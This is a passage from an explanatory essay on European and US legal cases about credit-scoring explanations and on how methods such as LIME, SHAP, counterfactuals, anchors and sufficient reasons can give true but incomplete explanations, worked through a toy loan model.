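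The CJEU suggested one such way, saying the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the bureau to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual, a statement of changes to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. The lender in the loan example could tell the applicant about her postcode, or about her credit history and card balances together, because changing the postcode alone or the other two together would have led to a different result. The CJEU did not specify which variations, or how many, a company must mention. It also said only that the national court "could" find this sufficient, so the passage does not require every explanation to include a counterfactual.

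### Who decides what is secret?

The bureau's main defence against CK was that its method was a trade secret. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant field, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Many scoring formulas would meet this definition. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, excluded any access that would compromise a company's business or trade secrets.

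The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. The interests on each side must be weighed case by case, so a member state can't fix the result in advance. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides whether the recipient may see all of it or only part.

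The Viennese court had raised this possibility. It drew on the EU directive on trade secrets, which lets judges in secrecy disputes limit who may read certain documents or attend certain hearings. In CK's case, the procedure could let a judge check the bureau's answer against the list of other people's scores without showing CK the list.

This is an improvement for recipients because a company can no longer decide alone what is secret. But an authority or court is likely to see the information only if there is a dispute, since a lender is unlikely to send its formula to a regulator every time it writes a refusal letter. CK had to go through several courts over a €10 contract, and the CJEU's ruling, which came more than five years after the 2019 decision in her favour, only sent the case back to Vienna.

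### The four SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided four parallel cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (ntv, 2026) reported the same day that the court had overturned the earlier judgments and that the cases would return to Dresden for a new hearing. SCHUFA had won all four appeals and celebrated in a press release. But the full reasons, summarised two days later in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the outcome suggests.

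In 2023 SCHUFA sent each of the four claimants a letter with their stored data and a table of the scores it had supplied to businesses over the previous twelve months. For each score, the table listed the date, the value, a rating level, the estimated probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. The types included past payment defaults, recent credit activity, current use of credit, length of credit history and, in some circumstances, address data. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the claimants found this insufficient because they wanted to know about the procedure that produced the numbers.

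This was more than Dun & Bradstreet had told CK, but it did not show how much each type of data counted. Blasek (2025) describes the same gap in conference slides about SCHUFA. People learned roughly how SCHUFA calculated their score, for example that it used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, but not which individual items went into the calculation or how much weight each had.

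A table like SCHUFA's would only partly help the applicant in the loan example. It would presumably rate her income as low risk and her credit history, card balances and postcode as high risk. She would learn that her postcode had counted against her, which the lender's letter left out. But she would not learn that it had lost her twice as many points as either her credit history or her card balances, so she would have no reason to think it had decided the case.

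The Higher Regional Court of Dresden ruled largely for the claimants in October 2025. Hubrig reads its decision as requiring SCHUFA to disclose the weights of its criteria almost without exception. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the decision that went against SCHUFA. The Dresden court must now examine separately whether each score determined how a business treated the claimant. The claimants must also reword two of their requests, which the judges found too vague.

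For any score that was decisive, however, SCHUFA will have to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. Rijo reports that it cannot refuse just by calling the method a business secret. This duty to explain is more specific than anything the CJEU required. In the loan example, the applicant would learn that her postcode mattered more than her credit history or card balances, though it is less clear whether she would get the figures. Because SCHUFA would be explaining types of data, each of which may include many separate items, someone could learn that her recent credit activity had hurt her score without learning which application was responsible.

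The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive, because a rejected customer has little chance of showing directly why a bank refused her. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal soon follows, courts should now presume that the score was the cause. SCHUFA can probably still try to rebut this presumption by showing that the bank had another reason. The judges named six higher regional courts that had previously demanded too much proof from consumers.

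Hubrig is much more critical of the judgments for giving people a right to the deeper explanation only after a score has caused them a concrete disadvantage, such as losing a loan or a flat. In her view, this turns a right that should let citizens examine the systems that assess them into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Her objection is reasonable, but it matters less for people who have already been refused, and most laws on explanations are written for that situation. The restriction is probably worst for those who want to compare explanations across many customers, including customers who got the loan.

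The judgments also touch on a problem that came up in CK's case. Each of SCHUFA's letters gave the claimant a "base score", a percentage that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers, while businesses receive different scores. In Blasek's example, someone with a base score of 99.62% had separate scores of 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for online and mail-order shops. The judges questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, presumably because no business uses it to make decisions. If it doesn't, consumers may have no right to an explanation of the number they know best. Even if they received a perfect explanation of it, they would not learn why a bank had refused them.

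The claimants' letters date from 2023. SCHUFA has since begun to replace its scoring model with one that uses twelve criteria, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. Hubrig argues that the judgments will still matter because the judges interpreted the GDPR and did not only rule on an old formula. This seems right, at least for the trade secret argument, which other bureaus will probably use too.

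### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty in these cases was for decisions about Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The events took place between 2018 and 2022.

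The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority separately found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making.

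Only the second finding concerns information, and it rests on Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The authority therefore found that drivers knew too little about the system in general. The summary includes no finding that Uber gave any driver a misleading reason for losing access to the app.

The size of the fine is a weak guide to the penalty for poor explanations, because the summary gives a single amount for both violations and presents the automated decisions as the main reason for it. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet. The authority found that the violations have stopped. A company could also avoid a similar fine by adding human reviewers, which might weaken its duty to explain.

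### Earnest and the missing reasons

A US case comes closer to the problem of a missing decisive factor. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). She relied on the state's consumer protection law and alleged, among other things, that Earnest had broken the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by sending inaccurate and unspecific adverse action notices.

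The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how this allegedly happened. When Earnest's employees refused an application manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used educational inputs that included the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the "cohort default rate", but various versions of the menu left out some of these inputs. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee chose a different reason from it.

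Earnest later used a separate model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes that model failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application without being able to see how it had reached its result.

The cohort default rate closely resembles the postcode in the loan example. The US Department of Education publishes the rate for each college, and it measures how often that college's former students default on their loans. An applicant cannot change it, and it describes other people's behaviour. According to the attorney general, Earnest used the rate in a model for refinancing student loans until September 2017, and this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. An applicant who knew that her college had counted against her might have asked whether this was discriminatory, but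 she would have had much less reason to ask if her notice cited something else.

A notice of this kind was an omission, as defined here, if the reason the employee picked had contributed to the decision but a decisive one was missing from the menu. The notice was false if the reason picked had played no part in the decision. The settlement document does not distinguish between these cases. It alleges that the practice produced inaccurate reasons "in some instances", but it does not trace any individual refusal from the model's calculation to the letter. It also does not establish that the allegations are true, because Earnest denied them and settled without admitting anything.

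The remedies are more informative than the payment. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions and to check that every reason on every notice is accurate. It must also stop using school rank and the cohort default rate in its models. For each application, it must keep the inputs and the model's prediction and record how it used the prediction. A regulator with those records could recalculate a decision and compare it with the notice the applicant received, which nobody in the European cases seems to have done.

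### Did anyone leave out a factor on purpose?

None of these cases proves that a company deliberately left a decisive factor out of an explanation. Earnest comes closest, but the attorney general alleged only that the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That wording covers carelessness as well as intent, and a badly maintained menu could plausibly explain what happened. In CK's case, the contradiction between the two assessments looks suspicious, but the CJEU did not decide whether it was real or why it arose.

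The law gives courts and regulators little reason to investigate motives. The ECOA rules require lenders to give accurate and specific reasons, regardless of whether errors come from dishonesty or bad software, and the GDPR's test likewise concerns what the company explained. Regulators usually won't try to prove intent when they can win without it.

These cases also probably would not have arisen if the omissions had been well hidden. SCHUFA's claimants sued because they could see that something was missing. CK was denied a phone contract because of a credit bureau's assessment, but the same bureau told her that her credit was very good. Someone who receives a short, plausible letter about her credit history and card balances has no such contradiction to point to, and will probably try to pay off her cards rather than sue.

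## What do explanation methods compute, and what makes them faithful?

A lender's explanation letter often begins as a post-hoc explanation generated by software, which the lender then turns into sentences. The main kinds of post-hoc explanation are surrogates, attributions, counterfactuals and sufficient reasons. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it agrees with the model, but they test agreement differently for each kind. A lender's claim that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the lender names the test.

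The loan model is small enough to work out all four by hand. Some of them compare the applicant with other people, so suppose that 50% of the lender's applicants have a low income, 50% have a short credit history, 40% have high card balances and 20% live in a listed postcode (the Regulation B example assumed 80%). Suppose too that these traits are independent of one another. The average score is then 100 − 10 − 7.5 − 6 − 6 = 70.5, and the lender refuses a quarter of its applicants.

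### Surrogates and LIME

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the real one and takes its place in the explanation. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to imitate a model only in the neighbourhood of one case. For a loan applicant it works like this:

1. The software makes many altered copies of her data, changing some inputs and leaving the others alone.
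2. It runs the real model on each copy and records the result.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from her.
4. It fits a simple formula to the recorded results, using no more than K inputs.

The fitting step looks for the formula g with the smallest weighted error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the real model, x is the applicant, z is an altered copy of x, D is the distance between x and z, and σ controls how fast the weights shrink as D grows. The limit K keeps the explanation short.

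If K is 4, LIME recovers the loan formula exactly, since that formula is already as simple as a surrogate. If K is 2, it keeps the inputs with the largest effects, which are the postcode and income. Ignoring the weights, and assuming that the copies have each description half the time, the result is

Surrogate score = 85 − 20L − 30P

The constant is 85 instead of 100 because credit history and card balances each lower the score by 7.5 points on average. The surrogate gives the applicant a score of 55, which is also a refusal, and her postcode accounts for the whole 30-point drop from 85.

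The usual test of a surrogate is how closely its results match the model's, for example how often the two make the same decision. This one matches the loan model's decision for 89% of applicants. It wrongly refuses 3% of applicants, who live in listed postcodes and have no other mark against them, and wrongly approves 8%, who live elsewhere and have all three of the other marks.

A surrogate can have a high rate of agreement and still leave out a decisive factor. For example, one applicant has a good income and low card balances, but he has a short credit history and lives in a listed postcode. He scores 55, and either a longer credit history or a different postcode would have got him the loan, so both are decisive factors. The surrogate correctly predicts his refusal but doesn't use credit history. About 5% of all applicants are in this position, with either credit history or card balances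 as the missing factor, and the lender counts all of them as agreement.

Surrogates can still be useful for finding a decisive factor. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky otherwise. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw the same pictures both times, so the explanations changed their minds.

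### SHAP and other attributions

An attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most popular attribution method. SHAP relies on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

SHAP needs a way to calculate a result when only some of the inputs are known. In the common version, the software keeps the applicant's own values for a set S of inputs and fills in the rest from background data, the group of people with whom it compares her. The average result is v(S). With no inputs known, v is simply the average score of 70.5. The contribution of input i is then

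φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S that lacks i. The second bracket is the change in the average when the software learns the applicant's value for i. The first is the share of all possible orders of learning the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average effect of learning i, over every order.

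When a model only adds up weighted inputs, the order in which they are considered makes no difference. Lundberg and Lee show that each input's Shapley value is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

| Input | Calculation | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −30 × (1 − 0.2) | −24 |
| Card balances | −15 × (1 − 0.4) | −9 |
| Credit history | −15 × (1 − 0.5) | −7.5 |
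| Income | −20 × (0 − 0.5) | +10 |
| Total | | −30.5 |

The contributions add up to the difference between the average score of 70.5 and her score of 40. Her postcode clearly made the largest contribution, and her good income helped.

The order in which SHAP adds the factors does matter if the lender explains the decision instead of the score. A quarter of all applicants are refused, and this applicant was refused, so SHAP divides up the 75 percentage points between 25% and 100%. Adding her postcode first raises her chance of refusal from 25% to 85%, or 60 points, while adding it last raises the chance from 20% to 100%, or 80 points. Averaged over all 24 orders, her postcode contributes 66.7 points, card balances 10, credit history 8.7 and income −10.3 (these add up to 75 before rounding).

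Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive attribution meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the result and the baseline ("local accuracy"), an absent input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. People who check an attribution mostly rely on the first condition, which is easy to verify.

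It is also easy to satisfy. The lender could compare her with one applicant who has a spotless record and scores 100, instead of with the average applicant. The values would then be −30 for postcode, −15 each for credit history and card balances, and 0 for income, which add up to −60 and give the same score of 40. Both sets of numbers meet the requirement, although her income helped her in one and had no effect in the other. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions like this choice of comparison, and that anyone who publishes one should state them. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

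Sarpong and Commey follow common usage in calling the adding-up condition "completeness". The word is unfortunate, because numbers can add up without showing which inputs were decisive. For example, a woman outside the listed postcodes who has all three of the other marks scores 50. Her SHAP values against the average applicant are −10 for income, −9 for card balances, −7.5 for credit history and +6 for postcode. If she takes 7.5 as the points she lost for her short credit history, she will calculate that fixing it would raise her score to 57.5, still a refusal. It would actually raise her score to 65, and she would get the loan. The SHAP value is smaller than the real effect because it compares her with the average across all applicants, half of whom also have a short credit history.

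A full list of SHAP values at least includes every input. If the lender dropped the postcode from the first table but still gave the average and the total, the applicant could see that the remaining values add up to −6.5 and leave 24 points unaccounted for. But if a letter lists only the top few reasons, without numbers, the applicant can't check for omissions this way.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual states only changes that would have reversed the decision, so it doesn't have to assign a number to each input. Wachter and colleagues write that it ideally describes the closest possible world with the other result, meaning the one that differs least from reality.

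*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong from weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual is the smallest change to a case that changes the model's decision. A weak counterfactual is any case with a different decision. Most software searches by trial and error and stops at something reasonably close, so recipients usually get a weak counterfactual and can't count on a strong one.

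With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 15 ways to change the applicant's data, and eight of them lead to approval. If distance is the number of inputs changed, the closest is the postcode on its own:

"You would have been approved if your address had been outside the listed postcodes."

The test of a counterfactual is validity, which means that the change would reverse the decision. All eight pass, including the one in which she has a *lower* income, a longer credit history and another postcode. She would indeed be approved, with a score of 65, but that would be a very odd thing to tell someone. Seven of the eight include the postcode, and the other is the familiar pair of credit history and card balances, but validity doesn't distinguish between them. Even a strong counterfactual can be incomplete. The man with a short credit history and a listed postcode has two equally close ways to be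 approved, and a lender that tells him only one of them has still given him a valid explanation.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a version that avoids this problem by covering every closest change. For the man, the explanation would be "a longer credit history or an unlisted postcode". If the lender measures distance by the number of inputs changed, this version must list all of a person's decisive factors, because changing any one of them is enough to change the decision. It takes a lot of computation when the closest changes involve several inputs at once, and Ignatiev and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible when inputs have unlimited possible values.

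Their own proposal is shorter. It lists some inputs to change and some to keep, chosen so that the new decision is guaranteed whatever values the other inputs take. The applicant could learn that she would be approved with an unlisted postcode and her present income, regardless of her credit history and card balances. This is considerably more useful than the plain counterfactual, because she would know that approval doesn't depend on the rest of her finances staying the same. But it still gives only one route to approval, and there may be others.

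### Sufficient reasons and anchors

The methods so far look for what would change a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that fixes it. If x is the applicant and S is a set of inputs, S is sufficient when

every possible applicant who has the same values as x on S gets the same decision as x.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, also require the set to be minimal, so that removing any input would break the guarantee. Other researchers call such a set an abductive explanation.

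Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give a simple procedure for finding one. Start with everything about the applicant and try to drop each input in turn. If anyone who matches her on the remaining inputs would get a different decision, put the input back. For the loan applicant it goes as follows:

1. Drop income. People with her other three marks score 40 at best, so the refusal stands and income stays out.
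2. Drop credit history. People with high card balances and a listed postcode score 55 at best, so credit history stays out too.
3. Drop card balances. Someone with only a listed postcode can score 70, so card balances go back in.
4. Drop the postcode. Someone with only high card balances can score 85, so the postcode goes back in.

The result is {postcode, card balances}. Trying card balances before credit history gives {postcode, credit history} instead. These are the only two sufficient reasons for refusing her. Credit history and card balances together aren't a sufficient reason, because people who share both with her can still score 70. So the lender's letter doesn't give a sufficient reason, although both of its statements are true.

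Each step requires a check over every possible applicant. With four yes-or-no inputs there are only 16, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰, so practical methods have to use the model's structure. Darwiche and Hirth do this by converting the model into a logical circuit of a convenient form, and Ignatiev and colleagues have applied their related methods to tree-based models and small neural networks. For models that don't permit this, the check can be approximated statistically.

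Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call a rule an anchor if the decision stays the same for most of the cases that satisfy it. The test is precision:

precision(A) = the share of cases satisfying rule A that get the same decision as x

They generally require a precision of at least 95%. The software starts with an empty rule and keeps adding whichever condition raises precision the most, estimating precision from samples. In the loan example, the empty rule has a precision of 25%, because 25% of applicants are refused. Adding the postcode raises it to 85%, while adding card balances would raise it only to 40% and credit history to 36%. Adding either credit history or card balances to the postcode then raises it to 100%. Ribeiro and colleagues would prefer {postcode, credit history}, because it covers 10% of applicants and {postcode, card balances} covers 8%.

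Anchors can be revealing. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor was the rule that the person was male, black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had not committed a crime against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe anchors as faithful "by construction", which is fair if faithful means precise. But *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), their paper on an earlier version of the method, points out that a rule so specific that only one person satisfies it is perfectly precise and useless. A rule can also leave out a decisive factor and still reach 95% precision if the value that would reverse the decision is rare enough among the people the rule covers.

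### Why an exact sufficient reason includes every decisive factor

An exact sufficient reason, meaning one that allows no exceptions, can't leave out a decisive factor. Suppose that changing input i alone would reverse the decision about an applicant x, and let x′ be the same applicant with only i changed. If a set S doesn't contain i, then x and x′ have the same values on everything in S. If S were an exact sufficient reason for the decision about x, x′ would have to get the same decision. But x′ gets a different one, so every exact sufficient reason for the decision about x must contain i.

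The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, how many inputs it has or which people are in the background data. It doesn't require the reason to be minimal either.

The reverse also holds for minimal reasons. If no change to i alone would reverse the decision, then all the other inputs together are sufficient, and removing the unnecessary ones leaves a minimal reason without i. So the decisive factors are exactly the inputs that appear in every minimal sufficient reason. For the loan applicant, {postcode, credit history} and {postcode, card balances} share only the postcode.

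Darwiche and Hirth prove a closely related result about discrimination. They call a decision biased if it would change for someone who differs only in protected features such as gender or ethnicity, and show that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature. With a single protected feature, this is the same result as above. With several, the sufficient reasons need not all contain the same one. A decision might have one sufficient reason that includes the applicant's gender and another that includes her ethnicity, and neither feature would be decisive alone.

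The result also follows from a fact that Ignatiev and colleagues use, which is that every minimal sufficient reason shares at least one input with every minimal set of changes that can reverse the decision. The applicant's minimal sets of changes are {postcode} and {credit history, card balances}. A sufficient reason must therefore include postcode and at least one of credit history and card balances.

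A single sufficient reason is guaranteed to contain every decisive factor, but it can also contain other inputs, and the recipient can't tell which are which. An applicant who receives {postcode, credit history} might reasonably conclude that a longer credit history would have been enough, when it would have left her at 55. She would need both of her sufficient reasons, or a counterfactual, to see that only the postcode was decisive.

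The guarantee also depends on checking "every possible applicant". Some lenders might prefer to check only combinations of inputs that occur among real people, and Sonna and Grastien study sufficient reasons restricted in this way. The proof then fails whenever x′, the applicant with one input changed, is a combination the lender has ruled out.

Sonna and Grastien are mainly concerned with proxies, which the proof doesn't address. In the German credit data they use, the model rated a man called Yahya a good risk, and the sufficient reason he received included being single and wanting a car but not his gender. No single woman had applied for a car loan, so only men in the data could satisfy that reason. His gender was not a decisive factor, since changing it alone would have made no difference, yet Sonna and Grastien argue that the decision still favoured him as a man. A sufficient reason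 is a guarantee about the inputs as the model receives them, so it will include a postcode that stands in for ethnicity but won't reveal that the postcode is a proxy.

### True statements and missing ones

The table shows the explanation each method ordinarily gives for the applicant's refusal and the test it has to pass. Every explanation includes her postcode. The last column is about people in general.

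| Method | Explanation of her refusal | Test of faithfulness | Could it pass and still leave out a decisive factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with two inputs | 85 − 20L − 30P | Agrees with the model's decisions (here 89%) | Yes |
| SHAP | Postcode −24, card balances −9, credit history −7.5, income +10 | Values add up to the gap of −30.5 | A full list includes it, but perhaps with a small number; a short list may not |
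| Counterfactual | Approved with an unlisted postcode | The change reverses the decision | Yes, unless it covers every closest change |
| Anchor | Listed postcode and short credit history | At least 95% of matching cases get the same decision | Yes, if the reversing value is rare |
| Exact sufficient reason | Postcode with either credit history or card balances | All matching cases get the same decision | No |

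Most of these tests check whether an explanation is true, which is separate from whether it is complete. An explanation is complete if it includes every decisive factor. The lender's letter about credit history and card balances is true but incomplete. Listing all four inputs with their exact weights would make it complete, though not concise.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, make a similar distinction with two measures. One of them, decision fidelity, is high if someone could work out the correct decision from the input and the explanation, even if the explanation omits some relevant inputs. In their example, gender influences a hiring model, but one candidate's qualifications and social skills are good enough on their own to lead to a job offer. An explanation that mentions only the qualifications and skills has high decision fidelity even though gender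 played a part.

This case is milder than the loan, because the candidate's gender was not decisive and she would have got the job anyway. But decision fidelity is no stricter when the factor is decisive. Anyone who reads a letter listing two things that counted against the applicant will correctly guess that the lender refused her.

Explanation fidelity, their other measure, compares an explanation with a trusted reference explanation:

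explanation fidelity = 1 − (size of the difference between the two) / (size of the reference)

Suppose the SHAP values are the reference and the letter gives the correct values for credit history and card balances but nothing for the other two inputs. In ordinary geometric length, the difference is √(24² + 10²) = 26 and the reference is about 28.5, so the letter scores only 0.09, which is low enough to reveal the omission. But the score doesn't measure completeness, since a letter that gave only the postcode would be complete for this applicant and score 0.46. The measure also needs a reference that everyone trusts. If the lender supplies the reference and leaves the postcode out of it, a letter without the postcode can score a perfect 1.

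Ribeiro and colleagues tested directly for missing inputs in the original LIME paper. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words to judge any product review, then counted how many of those words LIME's explanations recovered. The average was more than 90%. That is a good result, but each explanation had room for ten words, enough to include every word the classifier used. The researchers also had to know in advance which words those were, which is possible only with models simple enough to understand without LIME.

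### How researchers look for missing parts of a circuit

Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, separates faithfulness from completeness most clearly. Researchers try to explain how a model performs one narrow task by finding a circuit, a small set of the model's internal components that carries out the task. They test a circuit by disabling all the other components and checking whether the model can still do the task.

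*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the right person's name. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. The full model scored 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 (13%) of that, close enough to count as a faithful explanation by the usual standard.

But when the researchers disabled the components that mainly supplied the name, others that had seemed unimportant supplied it instead. A circuit without these backups would closely match the full model in normal conditions but lack some of the components that can do the task. The paper therefore introduced two more criteria. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing unnecessary. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for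 Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists all three criteria as standard in the field.

The original test of completeness disables the same components in the circuit and in the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. Checking too few combinations of components can give unreliable results, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a test that needs less computation. It removes the whole circuit from the model and measures how well the rest performs the task. If the rest can still do the task, the circuit was incomplete.

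The test that takes less effort would not work well on the lender's letter. Giving the applicant a long credit history and low card balances removes the letter's two reasons and gets her approved, so the letter would appear complete. To detect the postcode's effect, one has to keep the stated reasons fixed and change the unstated inputs one at a time.

A more complete explanation is also longer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports results on all three criteria for a circuit that lets a model pick up a task from examples in its instructions. A version with 79 attention heads, a common type of component, kept about 60% of the full model's margin in favour of the right answer. A version with 189 heads did better than the full model. The paper describes this larger version as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but not as the small, tidy circuit that researchers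 usually hope for.

For a refused applicant, an explanation that only has to include every decisive factor is less demanding, because it can leave out backups. Someone with all four marks against her has no decisive factor, so any letter to her would be complete in this sense, even one that never mentioned her postcode. Nobody in the loan model has more than three decisive factors, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, an applicant who misses the threshold by one point may have dozens.

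## How can a true explanation leave out the decisive factor?

Before using any of these methods, someone at the lender must decide which inputs the method may change, whom it compares the applicant with, how often a rule must hold, and how many reasons to give in the letter. Each of these decisions can remove the postcode from the explanation of her refusal without making any statement in it false. Each also has an ordinary justification, so a lender could leave the postcode out without meaning to hide it.

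### Advice about what she can change

A lender might tell its software to look only for counterfactuals that change income, credit history or card balances, because few people would move house to get a loan. Seven of the eight sets of changes that would get the applicant approved include her postcode, so the software can find only one:

"You would have been approved with a longer credit history and lower card balances."

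This is true, since she would score 70, and neither change would be enough alone.

The lender could get the same result without excluding any input by choosing how to measure distance. If distance is the number of inputs changed, changing the postcode alone is the closest counterfactual. If the lender instead measures straight-line distance in points, changing the postcode is a distance of 30, while changing credit history and card balances is a distance of √(15² + 15²), or about 21.2. The advised changes to her finances are then the smallest that would reverse the decision.

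Barocas and colleagues explain that no measure of distance is neutral. Income and years in a job have different units, so to compare them, software usually scales each by how much it varies in the lender's data. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice.

They also warn that people may change things an explanation doesn't mention, because nobody told them not to. The applicant could spend years building up a credit history and paying off her cards while working fewer hours. With a low income and a listed postcode, she would score 50, and the lender would refuse her again. Someone with the same finances in an unlisted postcode would score 80. So leaving the postcode out of the explanation can hurt her even if she only wants to know how to get the next loan.

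### Comparing her with her neighbours

Attributions depend on the background data. Suppose the lender compares the applicant only with people from the listed postcodes, who have the same mix of incomes, credit histories and card balances as everyone else. Their average score is 100 − 10 − 7.5 − 6 − 30 = 46.5. Like her, they all lose 30 points for their postcode, so the postcode's SHAP value is −30 × (1 − 1) = 0.

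| Input | All applicants | Listed postcodes only | Approved applicants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −24 | 0 | −28.8 |
| Card balances | −9 | −9 | −10.2 |
| Credit history | −7.5 | −7.5 | −8.6 |
| Income | +10 | +10 | +8.5 |
| Total | −30.5 | −6.5 | −39.1 |
| Group's average score | 70.5 | 46.5 | 79.1 |

In every column, the total equals the difference between the group's average and her score of 40, so all three attributions pass the usual test. The middle column compares her only with people from the same postcodes, so it can't show the effect of living there. The lender refuses 85% of applicants from those postcodes, so the column mostly explains why she scored a little lower than other people the lender also refused. A lender could still defend the column as a fair comparison with her neighbours.

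Bordt and colleagues built a similar example with two population groups. When they compared a person only with others in her group, one input received nearly all the credit for the decision, but when they compared her with everyone, a different input did. Under Regulation B, American lenders can likewise choose between two accepted comparison groups.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that Shapley values differ in how they use the model and the data, so there are many of them despite Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one attribution satisfies their conditions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets ordinary SHAP values as explaining why someone got this score and not the average one, and notes that there may be no possible case with the average score. In the loan model, for instance, nobody can score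 the average of 70.5.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person who receives an explanation should choose the comparison group. They tested this on a model of loans from Lending Club, an American lending company, using a high-income borrower whom the model would have rejected. Compared with all applicants, his credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each contributed 0.00 to his predicted risk of default. Compared with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of accounts he had recently opened was the largest factor in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, but the choice of group determined whether the other three appeared at all.

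A recipient can't allow for the choice of background data unless she knows about it. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that interpreting Shapley values usefully requires access to that data, which a refusal letter is unlikely to include.

Even a lender that always compares people with its general population may get different results from one run to the next, because the software usually uses a small random sample of that population. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same software twice on one confident prediction that a loan applicant was a bad risk, using samples of 100 people and keeping the model and the applicant's data the same. In one run, the top three reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the other, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit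 history. A lender that ran the software only once would not know that it could have sent the applicant a completely different list.

### A rule with a few exceptions

An anchor needs to hold for only 95% of the cases it covers. Consider this one:

"We refuse applicants who have a short credit history and high card balances."

In the population used so far, half of the people with both problems have a good income. Those who also live outside the listed postcodes get the loan, so the rule holds for only 60% of cases and fails the test. But people with both problems might well tend to have low incomes too. If only one in 16 has a good income, regardless of postcode, the share who get the loan is 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.05, and the rule holds for exactly 95%.

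The rule passes because it covers so few applicants with her good income, credit history and card balances. Of those applicants, 80% get the loan, and she is refused only because of her postcode. The proof about exact sufficient reasons doesn't apply because an anchor may have exceptions, and someone who differs from her only in postcode is one.

The method could even select this rule over the one about a listed postcode and a short credit history, because it gives priority to anchors that cover more people. If credit history and card balances remain independent, this rule covers 20% of applicants and the other covers 10%. A search that always began with the most informative single condition would start from the postcode and might miss this rule, but a broader search could find it.

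### The top four reasons

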